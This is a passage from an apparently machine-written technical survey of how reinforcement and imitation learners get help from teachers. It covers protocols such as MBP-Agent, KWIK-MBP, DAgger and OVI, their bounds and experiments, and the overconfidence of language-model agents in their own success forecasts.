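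The one-action test can also trigger when little is wrong. A mistake that lowers the value by 2 twenty steps into the episode lowers the value at the start by only 2 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.24. With ε = 0.5, the teacher will give a trace, but the trace is not valid. Walsh and colleagues remark that an optimal teacher gives only valid traces, which is true if the teacher compares whole policies but not if it applies the one-action test with the same ε.

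A good plan can also trigger advice if the teacher would not have carried it through. Suppose the corridor also has an exit that leads straight back to the junction without a parcel, and a teacher who turns left would always take that exit. The teacher then values turning right at only 8.1, against 10 for turning left. With ε = 1, the teacher will object to the first step of a policy worth 14.2. Such traces aren't valid, so they don't count towards the bound, but they still take up the teacher's time.

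*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) considers a cruder test, in which the teacher takes over whenever the student picks an action the teacher would be unlikely to choose. If the teacher is a cautious driver who always follows the car in front, the student can never overtake. The paper instead proposes that the teacher take over only when it could earn more reward than the student by at least some threshold.

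In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the human judges the whole policy, as the definition of a valid trace requires. The agent faces a sequence of tasks and knows how each one works, but not the human's general preferences, which add to the reward in every task. It proposes a policy, and the human demonstrates optimal behaviour only if the proposal falls short of optimal by at least ε. The agent keeps a region of preferences that fit the demonstrations so far and acts on the preferences at its centre. Each demonstration cuts the region through that centre. Amin and colleagues prove that the human gives at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) demonstrations, where d is the number of unknown preference weights, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

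In these protocols, an agent that receives a demonstration can also infer that it did badly. An agent can manage without that information in some one-step tasks, where it gives an answer and then sees a correct one, whether or not its own was right. Several answers may be correct, so seeing a different one doesn't prove the agent wrong. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) calls it surprising that a learner could limit its mistakes without feedback. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that it can, and that its mistakes grow only logarithmically with the number of candidate reward functions. A simpler majority rule may make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of candidates.

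### Where the trace should begin

A teacher could also start its demonstration where the agent went wrong. The explain argument works from any state where the value of the teacher's policy exceeds that of the agent's by more than ε. If the teacher is optimal, this holds wherever the agent's action fails the one-action test, because nothing the agent does afterwards can be worth more than optimal behaviour. A trace from the state of the mistake would then always be valid for that state. However, someone has to put the agent or the teacher back into that state.

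Recent robotics work collects corrections from the point of failure for agents that learn by imitation, without reward. *DISEIL* (2026) restores an episode to the point the system marked as the failure and has the expert continue from there. On Push-T, a robot pushing task, it began to outperform the strongest alternatives after about 5 demonstrations. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) compares corrections with extra demonstrations from normal start states, using a robot arm that stacks blocks and places them in a basket. For the corrections, an operator took over after a missed grasp, a drop or a poor placement. With the same amount of extra data and training, the policy that received corrections did better over 50 trials per task.

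### Rules about objects

Walsh and colleagues apply their theorem to tasks involving objects, where one rule about picking up a block covers every block. In a notation called Stochastic STRIPS, each action has a precondition, which is a set of facts that must all be true, and a set of possible effects, each with a probability. For example, to put one block on another, the agent must be holding the first and the second must have nothing on top. The block then lands in place with probability 0.8, and otherwise nothing changes. If the precondition doesn't hold, the agent sees a distinct failure signal.

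The agent learns the preconditions with a conjunction learner. It learns the probabilities with a KWIK method based on linear regression, because two different effects can sometimes explain the same change and simple counting would not be enough. Someone has to tell the agent in advance which effects are possible. It then needs at most n traces per action to learn the preconditions, where n is the number of facts that might matter for that action.

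Before the first trace, the conjunction learner predicts that every action will fail, so the planner finds no plan to reach the goal. The agent then acts at random for H steps, or ends the episode if it can. The teacher sees a hopeless episode and responds with a trace. Walsh and colleagues describe this as requesting a trace, so the agent can in effect ask for help even though only the teacher is supposed to initiate advice. Asking this way uses up an episode and works only if the teacher is watching. At the junction, acting at random would also send the robot down the stairs on a third of its first moves.

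Walsh and colleagues' other class of rules has no failure signal, and the agent may not be able to tell which effect occurred. Suppose square 5 is the last, and a robot moves right by 2 squares on a good floor, by 1 on a frozen one, and not at all if there is a wall. A move from square 4 to square 5 doesn't show whether the floor was frozen, but it does rule out a wall. Walsh and colleagues therefore have the agent learn, for each effect, the conditions under which it does not occur. They prove that this works if the environment is deterministic and each action has only a small, fixed number of effects, all known in advance. It is an open question whether the approach extends to noisy environments.

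### All the demonstrations first

This protocol generalises Abbeel and Ng's, in which the teacher finishes before the agent starts. They worked on autonomous helicopters, for which deliberate exploration is dangerous. Their first crash happened when a human pilot, testing the limits of flight, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm records runs by the teacher, fits a model of the dynamics to them and computes a near-optimal policy for that model. It then tries the policy several times on the real system. If the average reward is within α/2 of the teacher's, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the failed runs to its data and fits the model again. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm stops after polynomially many rounds with a policy worth at most α less than the teacher's. This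 guarantee requires that the rewards are known and that the system is either a finite MDP or has dynamics that are linear in the controls and in known features of the state, with Gaussian noise.

The proof has no explain case. The initial runs make the model accurate for the teacher's policy, and Abbeel and Ng show that it stays accurate as later data is added. If the agent's policy does worse than the teacher's, the model's estimate of its value must have been too high, so running it has a fair chance of reaching an unknown state-action pair. The agent can therefore learn from its own failures without further input from the teacher.

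The theorem's guarantee requires a great many demonstrations at the start. For a task with three states, three actions, 20 steps and rewards of up to 3, the formula with α = 1 and δ = 0.05 gives about 6 × 10^14. That many is sufficient, but probably far more than necessary. The demonstrations don't all have to be good, since the proof requires an accurate model of only one good policy. Even bad demonstrations are enough if they visit the right states.

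A teacher who provides all the traces in advance can then leave, but has to guess what the agent will find difficult. Suppose a lock has an irrelevant switch that sticks only once in a thousand episodes. The teacher may never demonstrate what to do when it sticks. This matters little for average reward, which Abbeel and Ng measure. In Walsh and colleagues' protocol, the teacher shows the answer once the switch has stuck.

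Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, relax the assumption that the true system belongs to the class of models. They show that a model fitted only to a teacher's runs can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the teacher's, because the model may predict better outcomes than the agent would really get in places the teacher never went, which leads the agent there. Their method collects half of each new batch of data by running the current policy and takes the other half from a fixed source, such as expert demonstrations. The resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy that the fixed source covers well, as long as some model in the class predicts the collected data accurately.

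### Taxis, blocks and a Lego robot

Walsh and colleagues first tested MBP-Agent on Taxi, a simulated 5 × 5 grid with walls, a passenger and four possible destinations. The agent had to learn how to navigate and when it could pick up or drop off the passenger. The teacher gave a trace after an episode if the agent's policy was worse than the teacher's. MBP-Agent reached optimal behaviour in fewer episodes than DOORMAX, a KWIK-based agent that learns alone, and used 4 to 7 traces in each trial.

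The second experiment used three blocks, with a penalty of 1 per step. Each pick-up and put-down action worked 80% of the time, and each also had an unreliable version that did nothing 80% of the time. The teacher gave a trace after every episode, so the experiment did not test when to give advice. With an optimal teacher, the agent needed only one trace to learn the preconditions and to avoid the unreliable actions. It could avoid them without learning that they were unreliable, because the teacher never used them and the pessimistic model predicted that they would fail.

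Another teacher used the unreliable actions half of the time. The agent it taught saw both versions of the actions, estimated their probabilities and eventually behaved optimally, which its teacher never did. This agent performed about as well as a solo KWIK agent that knew the preconditions from the start. A KWIK agent that also had to learn the preconditions needed far more exploration. The results, averaged over 30 trials, suggest that the poor teacher helped mainly by revealing the preconditions, which are the hard part to learn alone. With four blocks the results were similar, but the agent needed two optimal traces instead of one.

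The last experiment moved the taxi task to a physical robot built from Lego Mindstorms. The robot drove on a platform 40 inches square under an overhead camera and used a motorised gripper to hold its passenger, a Rubik's cube (Subramanian and Littman, 2010, *Efficient Apprenticeship Learning with Smart Humans*). A person at a laptop watched each episode and, if the robot had acted suboptimally, drove it through the task from the start.

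In the version Walsh and colleagues report, the robot knew in advance which conditions it might meet but had to learn the effects of its actions and how likely each effect was. Teaching stopped once the robot had completed the task twice on its own from random starting positions.

| What the robot had to learn | Conditions | Traces | Learning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task, with behaviour at the walls given | 6 | 5 | 159 |
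| The task and behaviour at the walls | 60 | 10 | 516 |

Ten times as many conditions took only twice as many traces and about three times as many steps. Subramanian and Littman also report a demonstration in which the robot learned the task from one trace. The method therefore works with real motors and an imprecise camera, but two successes are a lenient standard. A robot that succeeded half of the time would have a one-in-four chance of passing on its first two attempts. Walsh and colleagues report no run without a teacher on the robot for comparison. Because this robot already had the list of conditions, it did not have to learn which facts must hold together before an action will work, the problem for which a teacher is most valuable in their theory.

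## How can a teacher avoid stepping in when the agent could learn alone?

MBP-Agent never explores on purpose, so it learns about an untried action mainly when a teacher's trace includes it. In a small MDP with no hidden combinations, the number of traces it needs can grow with the number of states times the number of actions. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison point out that it should need none of these traces, because an optimistic agent can learn such an MDP without a teacher.

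Making the agent more optimistic isn't enough, because a teacher who sees only poor results will interrupt it. For example, suppose a door opens when at least one of certain switches is up, a rule called a disjunction, and the agent doesn't know which of 12 switches matter. It starts by assuming that they all do, so it predicts that any raised switch will open the door. When it raises switch 1 and the door stays shut, it crosses that switch off and tries another. It finds a switch that works after at most 11 failures.

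A teacher who decides whether to help by looking at results will see an agent in front of a shut door and demonstrate how to open it. If the agent had already predicted that those actions would open the door, the demonstration corrects nothing. A cleverer agent could infer from a demonstration with only switch 7 up that switch 7 matters, but this agent would soon have found a working switch without help.

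### Counting interruptions

PAC-MDP-Trace limits the number of episodes in which the agent does much worse than its teacher. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison's teacher-interaction (TI) bound is instead the number of traces the teacher gives. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent takes only polynomially many steps between one trace and the next, or after the last one, under a policy with V_A < V_T − ε, where V_A and V_T are the true values of the agent's and the teacher's policies from the start state. The agent may therefore perform badly for a while, as long as the teacher rarely has to act.

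They prove that the TI bound is never larger than the PAC-MDP-Trace bound for the same agent and task. The new count reflects their judgement that a demonstration is far more burdensome than a step by the agent. That is reasonable for a simulated taxi but much less so for a helicopter.

### A learner that may guess or admit ignorance

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) lets the learner make a limited number of mistakes, which KWIK forbids, and also answer "I don't know", which the mistake-bound model forbids. The aim is to keep the "I don't know" answers few.

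Suppose the learner has N candidate rules and may make one mistake. For each input, it counts how many candidates predict yes and how many predict no. If the smaller group has at least √N members, the learner answers "I don't know", and the true answer then eliminates at least √N candidates. Otherwise it sides with the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than √N candidates remain, and the learner can avoid another mistake by answering "I don't know" whenever they disagree. In total it answers "I don't know" at most 2√N times. For 1,048,576 candidates this is 2,048 times, whereas a learner that may make no mistakes could need 1,048,575. A learner allowed m mistakes answers "I don't know" at most (m + 1)N^(1/(m+1)) times, which is 128 for three mistakes and the same number of candidates.

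Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to go up floor by floor, but with two you can start with bigger jumps, because you still have an egg left if the first one breaks.

The general method must track every candidate, which is impractical for large classes, but a simpler method works for disjunctions. When none of the conditions already known to matter holds, the learner counts the undecided conditions that hold. It answers "I don't know" if there is exactly one and predicts success if there are two or more. Each wrong prediction rules out at least two conditions, so the learner makes at most n/2 mistakes on n conditions. A refined version makes at most n/3. In *Learning Disjunctions*, Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2014) later developed fast algorithms with a near-optimal trade-off between mistakes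 and "I don't know" answers.

Sayedi and colleagues wanted to reduce mistakes because a mistake is usually worse than saying "I don't know". An agent with a teacher has another reason to avoid mistakes, because it can often resolve an "I don't know" by exploring, but if it wrongly predicts that something will fail, it may never try it. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison therefore adapt the model to noisy outcomes and call the result KWIK-MBP. It requires both the number of "I don't know" answers and the number of mistakes to be polynomial with probability at least 1 − δ.

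Their agent plans with a mixture of optimism and pessimism. It treats "I don't know" optimistically, as the KWIK agent does, and trusts every prediction, even a pessimistic guess, as MBP-Agent does. With the locked box that contains a random sum of money, the agent predicts that every untried combination will fail, so it waits for a teacher to show it one that works. It doesn't know how much the box pays on average, so it finds this out for itself once it can open the box.

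### The agent reports what it expects

The teacher still needs to know which kind of ignorance is behind a poor performance. In the new protocol, the agent starts each episode by reporting U_A, the value that its own model assigns to its policy from the start state. The teacher gives a trace before the agent acts if

U_A < V_T − ((k − 1)/k)ε.

Here k is a constant of at least 2. The learners are designed so that their predicted values are within ε/k of the true values once they know the relevant parts of the environment. An overconfident agent gets no trace and learns from its own failures.

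Suppose V_T = 10, ε = 1 and k = 4. The threshold is then 10 − 0.75 = 9.25, and an accurate report is within 0.25 of the truth. If the agent accurately reports 9.25 or more, its policy is worth at least 9, which is within 1 of the teacher's. The proof checks what happens in every other case:

| Report U_A | True value V_A | Trace? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 9.4 | No | The agent is good enough |
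| 9.5 | 11 | No | The agent underrates itself but beats the teacher |
| 12 | 4 | No | The agent's own failures can correct its model |
| 8.6 | 8.5 | Yes | The agent needs help and gets it |
| 9.1 | 9.2 | Yes | The agent was good enough, but the trace can still improve its model |
| 6 | 3 or 9.5 | Yes | Both the trace and the agent's own run can improve its model |

The traces in the last three rows are useful for the same reason as in the explain case of the original proof. In the agent's model, the teacher's policy has a value below 9.25 too, although the policy's true value is 10.

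Only pessimistic mistakes can lead to a trace. When the model answers "I don't know", the planner assumes the best imaginable outcome, so that answer can't make the model undervalue a policy. The TI bound is therefore polynomial in the number of pessimistic mistakes, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The agent at the door, whose guesses are all optimistic, would get no traces.

A larger k means fewer traces go to agents that are already good enough. With k = 10, the threshold falls to 9.1. But doubling k halves the error the learners are allowed, which roughly quadruples the number of samples they need to estimate a probability. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison note that increasing k can raise or lower the number of traces, depending on the problem.

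This protocol would not prevent the robot at the junction from taking the stairs. An optimistic robot that has never tried the stairs reports a value of 30. The teacher's policy has a lower value, 14.2, so the teacher stays silent.

### Blocks and berries

Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison tested the idea on the blocks task with reliable and unreliable actions, using a teacher who chose the unreliable ones half the time. They compared three agents over 30 trials. The KWIK agent always predicted a high value, so it never received a trace and had to search for the preconditions alone. The MBP agent learned the preconditions from its first trace, but kept receiving traces for several more episodes and used them to estimate the probabilities. The KWIK-MBP agent also learned the preconditions from one trace, then estimated the probabilities by itself, faster than the MBP agent because it explored what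 it didn't know. It received another trace only twice in the 30 trials, after unlucky samples had made its value estimate too low.

In the second task, the agent shares a row of five locations with a randomly moving monster, the wumpus. It loses 5 on each step while the wumpus is alive and earns 2 for picking a berry. The chance that an arrow kills the wumpus depends on the exact positions of both, so the agent is slow to learn it alone. The teacher hunts optimally but ignores the berries.

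The KWIK agent explored with little success. The MBP agent soon learned to hunt but rarely discovered that berries were worth picking. The KWIK-MBP agent found the berries on its own. Its reported value then dropped sharply, soon falling below the threshold, as it came to predict that it could do nothing except pick berries. The teacher therefore began to demonstrate hunting in the second episode, and by about the tenth it had almost stopped giving demonstrations. The agent learned to both kill the wumpus and pick berries, which its teacher never did, and its average reward overtook the MBP agent's between episodes 5 and 10. The transition learner in this test was a rule of thumb that predicted no change wherever it had little data, so the result supports the general idea more than the exact theorem.

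### When the report is wrong

The theorem allows for inaccurate reports, but it assumes that an overconfident agent will meet contrary evidence and learn from it in polynomial time. The KWIK agent in the blocks task violated this assumption. It needed help with the preconditions, but its optimism kept the teacher from stepping in.

A learner designed for the wrong kind of rule can cause the same problem permanently. For example, the conjunction learner, given the all-up-or-all-down lock, ends up predicting that every setting works. Its agent would always report a high value, so the teacher, who looks only at the report, would never step in. If an agent's reports are too low instead, the main harm is that the teacher wastes time.

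Current language models tend to make the first kind of error. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast their success on 100 difficult software repairs. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%, but its forecasts before starting averaged a 99% chance of success. Suppose success is worth 1, the teacher succeeds 90% of the time, ε = 0.1 and k = 4. The threshold is then 0.825, so a model that reports 0.99 gets no help.

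Newer models have the same tendency. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5, on 100 simulated household tasks. Before starting, the models generally expected to complete nearly all of them. Their confidence was still informative, since the chance that a correct forecast carried more confidence than an incorrect one was between 72% and 87%, depending on the model. A simple rescaling fitted to past results reduced the calibration error of all eight models. A teacher could make a similar correction by keeping a record of reports and results.

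Training can also make the agent's reports more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, gave a language-model agent a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. In a simulated household, the average gap between confidence and success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising which tasks it will fail is the more useful skill when the agent reports before the episode begins.

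However, perfect calibration would bring back the original problem of unnecessary interruptions. The agent at the door reports a high value because it hasn't yet learned which switches matter. A calibrated agent would predict that its first attempt will probably fail and report a low value, so the teacher would interrupt. The teacher can't judge from one number both how well the agent will do in this episode and whether it could learn the rest alone.

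### Watching without reports

Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison also describe a version in which the agent reports nothing. The teacher watches a block of episodes from the same start state and steps in only if the agent's average return is below the same threshold. The first part of the block gives the agent time to learn what it can learn efficiently by itself, which they call the "zone of tractable exploration". The second part is long enough for the teacher to estimate V_A to within ε/k.

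This version needs k ≥ 4 because both the teacher's estimate and the agent's prediction may now be wrong. With V_T = 10, ε = 1 and k = 4, each may be off by up to 0.25. If the average is below 9.25, the true value is therefore below 9.5, and the agent's prediction is below 9.75. The agent's model then undervalues the teacher's policy by more than 0.25, which is just enough for the argument that the trace will help.

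A teacher who watches results isn't misled by an agent's overconfidence, but watching results is slow. If an episode's return can lie anywhere between 0 and 20, the teacher needs about 11,800 episodes, under a standard bound, to estimate the average return to within 0.25 with 95% confidence. The teacher also has to know roughly how long the agent needs to explore, and an agent that is stuck has to wait until the end of the block for help.

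### Choosing what to show

So far the teacher has carried out the task as usual, which is often a poor way to teach. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012) gives the example of billiards. A strong player sets up easy shots, so a learner watching that player will rarely see a difficult shot.

Walsh and Goschin's teacher instead picks the examples that reveal the most about how the environment works. On the 20-switch lock with 5 irrelevant switches, a conjunction learner may need 6 ordinary traces. This teacher can open the lock, reverse all 5 irrelevant switches and open it again, which gives the learner the whole rule in 2 traces.

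The learner can infer more if it knows that the teacher chose the examples on purpose. Suppose it also knows that every relevant switch must be up for the lock to open. The teacher raises the 15 relevant switches, leaves the others down, and the lock opens. This one example is enough to identify the relevant switches, because a good teacher would not have raised a switch that doesn't matter. A learner that doesn't know it has a teacher, and makes no default assumptions, would also have to see the lock stay shut with each relevant switch down in turn, which makes 16 examples in all.

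The same reasoning speeds up learning probabilities. It normally takes about 740 flips to estimate a coin's bias to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A teacher who knows the true bias can stop as soon as the observed frequency is close to it, and a learner who knows the teacher does this can trust the frequency at that point. The expected number of flips then grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. Walsh and Goschin prove this for normally distributed noise and confirm it in simulations with coins.

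Such inferences are fragile, because a learner that misjudges the teacher's method will draw false conclusions. They also require the teacher to think about what the learner knows. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) found that language models' choices of what to show best matched those of an ideal teacher who does this. However, an exercise that improves human teaching didn't reliably improve the models' teaching.

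In an MDP, the teacher also has to travel between the states it wants to show. Walsh and Goschin prove that finding the shortest lesson is NP-hard, even without randomness, because it includes the problem of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Their practical method picks a useful set of examples, then always goes to the nearest remaining one. In the taxi task, a teacher using this method taught the preconditions of every action in 63 steps, or 45 if the learner could infer the rest from the teacher's choices. Teaching the whole model can still be wasteful if the agent needs to know only one good action.

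### A fixed amount of advice

A teacher may also have a limit on how often it can speak. Torrey and Taylor gave their teacher 1,000 messages in the game Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Each message named the best move in the current state. Using all the messages at the start made no significant difference to the more capable students. Sending them only in important states worked slightly better, and sending them only when the student was about to make a mistake in such a state worked better still. This last method required the student to announce each move in advance, which is a step-by-step counterpart of the value report.

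When the student did not announce its next move, the teacher tried to predict it from earlier moves. If both used the same description of the game, the predictions were right 79% to 86% of the time, and the resulting advice helped more than advice based on importance alone. When a more capable teacher watched a student with a cruder description, accuracy fell to 61%, and the advice helped slightly less than advice based on importance alone.

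Even teachers who averaged about 2,600 points helped students who could reach 3,800, as long as the teachers gave advice only to correct actual or predicted mistakes. Torrey and Taylor started all students with pessimistic estimates, because an optimistic student keeps trying new actions and is slow to repeat what the teacher advised. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) found that good advice depends on both the teacher's average score and how much its results vary relative to that average.

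Calling a teacher is a waste if the teacher can't solve the task either. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) have a small language model work through a stream of web tasks. When the small model fails, the system looks up similar past failures and calls a stronger model only if that model usually solved them. Together with a method for trimming the training examples, this reduced teacher calls by 22.6% on average at a similar success rate. On one set of 125 tasks, the number solved rose from 37.5 to 40.5 with one training method and fell from 44.5 to 40.5 with another.

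That system avoids calls that would fail, but it may still call the teacher when the student doesn't need help. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in training language models on mathematics. The student makes several attempts at each problem and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing if every attempt fails. It gets no hints for the first 15% of training. After that, it gets hints only on problems where all its attempts fail. The hints start with a general concept and move towards a concrete step. Only 17.4% of samples triggered hints, and the average score rose from 45.2% without hints to 50.9%. Giving hints from the start of training lowered the score by 9.2% in relative terms.

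Too much help can also remove the differences between attempts that the student learns from. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. With 8 attempts, this is about 99% when p is 50%, but only 8% when p is 1% or 99%. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this analysis to guide a teacher model that reads the student's training record, writes hints, and withdraws them as the student improves. Before using a hint for a whole class of tasks, the teacher compares the student's results with and without it. In a simulated household, students trained this way succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often than students trained without hints, when both were tested without hints. A fixed set of hints from earlier work lowered students' success rate by 8.1 points compared with no hints.

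## When should the agent ask, and what does an answer buy?

In the protocols described so far, the teacher mostly decided when to help. An agent that asks for help can ask about the states it actually reaches and stop asking about those it already understands. Most of the theory of asking comes from imitation learning, where the agent sees no rewards, so the theory's guarantees only compare the agent with the teacher.

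### How small errors compound

The simplest imitator copies the teacher by fitting a policy to its traces, treating each state and the action the teacher took there as an example. The usual theory of fitting rules to examples assumes that the rule will later be applied to the same kind of inputs. A copying agent breaks this assumption because its own actions determine what it sees next. After one mistake, it may be in a state that no trace covers, where it is likely to make another.

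Suppose a robot is following a teacher's route. On each step it has a 1% chance of taking a wrong action, and once it leaves the route it never returns. Counting the step of the mistake, it spends an average of 0.5 steps off the route in a 10-step episode, 2 in a 20-step episode, and 37 in a 100-step episode. Doubling the length of a short episode makes the average number of steps off the route about four times as large.

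Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the general bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, an episode lasts T steps, and the copy disagrees with the teacher with probability ε in the states the teacher visits. The copy's total cost then exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε, and in some tasks the excess does grow in proportion to T²ε. If each mistake added one unit of cost and the agent returned to the teacher's route at the next step, the excess would be only Tε.

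### Answers along the agent's own path

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The teacher carries out the task, and the agent fits a first policy to the recorded states and actions.
2. The agent runs its current policy.
3. For every state on that run, the teacher gives the action it would have taken there.
4. The agent adds these answers to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
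5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, the agent keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the teacher decides whether it agrees with the agent's action and, if not, what the agent should have done. In early rounds the teacher may also take control on a random share of the steps, because a poor first policy can otherwise fill the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

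After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

agent's cost ≤ teacher's cost + uTε + a constant.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The symbol ε now measures how much the best policy available to the agent disagrees with the teacher, averaged over the states the agent's policies visited. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 5, the bound on the extra cost is 5 plus the constant, compared with 100 for copying, which is the cost of failing on every step.

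The number of rounds must be roughly proportional to uT if each round supplies unlimited data, or to u²T² if it supplies only a few runs. The proof also needs a "no-regret" fitting method, one whose average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight over many rounds. Refitting to all the data is no-regret if the loss function is strongly convex, which is true for some simple models, such as regularised linear regression, but generally not for deep networks.

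The guarantee weakens when the teacher can't recover from the agent's mistakes. If the robot can fall down the staircase, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode. Then u is as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for copying. With DAgger, the agent also asks about a state only after reaching it, which is too late to prevent a fall.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, split the bound into two sources of loss. One is the disagreement that remains even for the agent's best available policy, which only a richer set of policies can reduce. The other is the regret of the fitting method divided by the number of rounds, which shrinks as the agent collects more answers. Their algorithm does not require convexity and works for any set of policies, but it needs samples that cover every state those policies might visit. A practical variant, Bootstrap-DAgger,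 drops this requirement and outperformed DAgger on several continuous control tasks.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off at any point. A human player supplied the correct steering. An agent that only copied the player's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover. The agent trained with DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and had stopped falling after 15. In Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program, the copying agent often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from a distance and so never showed what to do right next to one.

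### When copying is enough

For more than a decade, the difference between T² and T was the standard argument for asking the teacher. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that much of this difference disappears if the agent copies the teacher in the right way.

A copy that errs on 1% of steps will make at least one error in about 63% of 100-step episodes if its errors are independent. If they are concentrated, it may err at every step of 1 episode in 100 and make none in the other 99. The T² bound has to cover both the worst spread of errors and the worst rate of learning.

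Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of episodes that contain any disagreement. If the teacher's policy is deterministic, the teacher and the agent behave identically until their first disagreement, so this share is the same whichever of them is acting. An error measured on the teacher's episodes therefore does not grow when the agent acts. The agent's loss is at most this share times R, the largest total reward an episode can give.

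To keep the share small, the agent chooses the policy that makes the recorded traces most probable. Language models learn to predict the next word by the same criterion, known as log loss. Suppose the agent has n traces and a finite set of candidate policies, Π, that includes the teacher's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With 1,000 candidates, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 850 traces are enough to bring the loss below 0.1, whether an episode has 20 steps or 20,000. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the episode length H, and the loss grows in proportion to H. DAgger's bound grows at the same rate in favourable cases.

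Asking doesn't improve on this in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, whether it asks or not, has a loss of order H/n. This happens even though the teacher can recover from any mistake with a loss of at most 1, a condition that suits DAgger well. In their experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, they scaled the rewards to keep the teacher's total constant, and the loss from copying did not grow noticeably with episode length.

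These results require the teacher's policy to be among the candidates, and the candidates to share their parameters across time steps, as most neural networks do. If the agent learns a separate rule for each step, asking can still help, because the bound then depends on how much reward a single mistake can lose rather than on R. Asking can also help if the agent seeks out informative states. Foster and colleagues describe a task in which one state, which the teacher never visits, would immediately reveal which policy the teacher follows. An agent designed to go there needs only a few episodes, whereas DAgger does no better than copying, because it doesn't explore on purpose.

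The racing experiment probably violated the first condition, because the agent steered by a linear function of a 25 × 19 pixel image, which is unlikely to reproduce a human player's steering. If the condition was violated, Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, and DAgger's success in that experiment doesn't contradict their theorem.

### When the agent cannot represent its teacher

Agents often have less capacity than their teachers, for example when a small language model learns from a large one. Viano and colleagues showed that an agent that asks the teacher can learn with only a set of candidates for the teacher's value function, whereas recorded traces are not enough in general. Foster also co-wrote this paper, and the two results are consistent because they make different assumptions about what the agent can represent.

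A value function can be much simpler than a policy. Suppose a building has two equally good corridors, and the teacher chooses between them according to the pattern on the carpet. An agent that copies the teacher has to learn the carpet rule, while a value function only has to record that both corridors are equally good.

Such an agent knows that the corridors are equally good, so it takes either one. If the teacher has only ever taken the left one, no trace shows the agent how to continue from the right. Viano and colleagues construct a two-step task of this kind with three states and two candidate value functions. Any agent that learns from traces alone and derives its policy from these value functions loses at least 0.25 in expected reward in some version of the task, however many traces it has. An agent that can ask questions can solve this problem by querying the teacher in the unfamiliar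 corridor.

Their algorithm, OVI, learns what to do at the first time step, then at the second, and so on. For each time step it works as follows:

1. The agent uses the policy it has learned for earlier steps to reach a sample of states, and asks the teacher for an action in each.
2. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions.
3. It searches the candidate value functions for the one that most favours the teacher's answers over its own current choices.
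4. It raises the probability of the actions that this function values highly.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 many times and averages the resulting policies.

At each time step, the teacher's advantage is how much better the teacher's action is than the agent's in the state the agent visits, as measured by the teacher's true value function. The agent's total loss is the sum of these advantages. The agent doesn't know the true value function, but it is among the candidates, so if the advantage is small under every candidate, the true advantage is small too.

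To come within ε of the teacher with probability 1 − δ, OVI needs at most on the order of

H⁵ Q_max⁴ log(A) log(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴

queries, ignoring further logarithmic factors. Here Q_max is the largest total reward in an episode, A is the number of actions and |Q| is the number of candidate value functions. The size of the teacher's policy class and the number of states don't appear. The bound is still enormous. For H = 20, Q_max = 1, A = 3, |Q| = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 350 billion. A variant called OVI+ reuses the teacher's answers and reduces the expression to about 8 million, but the agent still has to act in the environment about as often as the original bound on queries requires.

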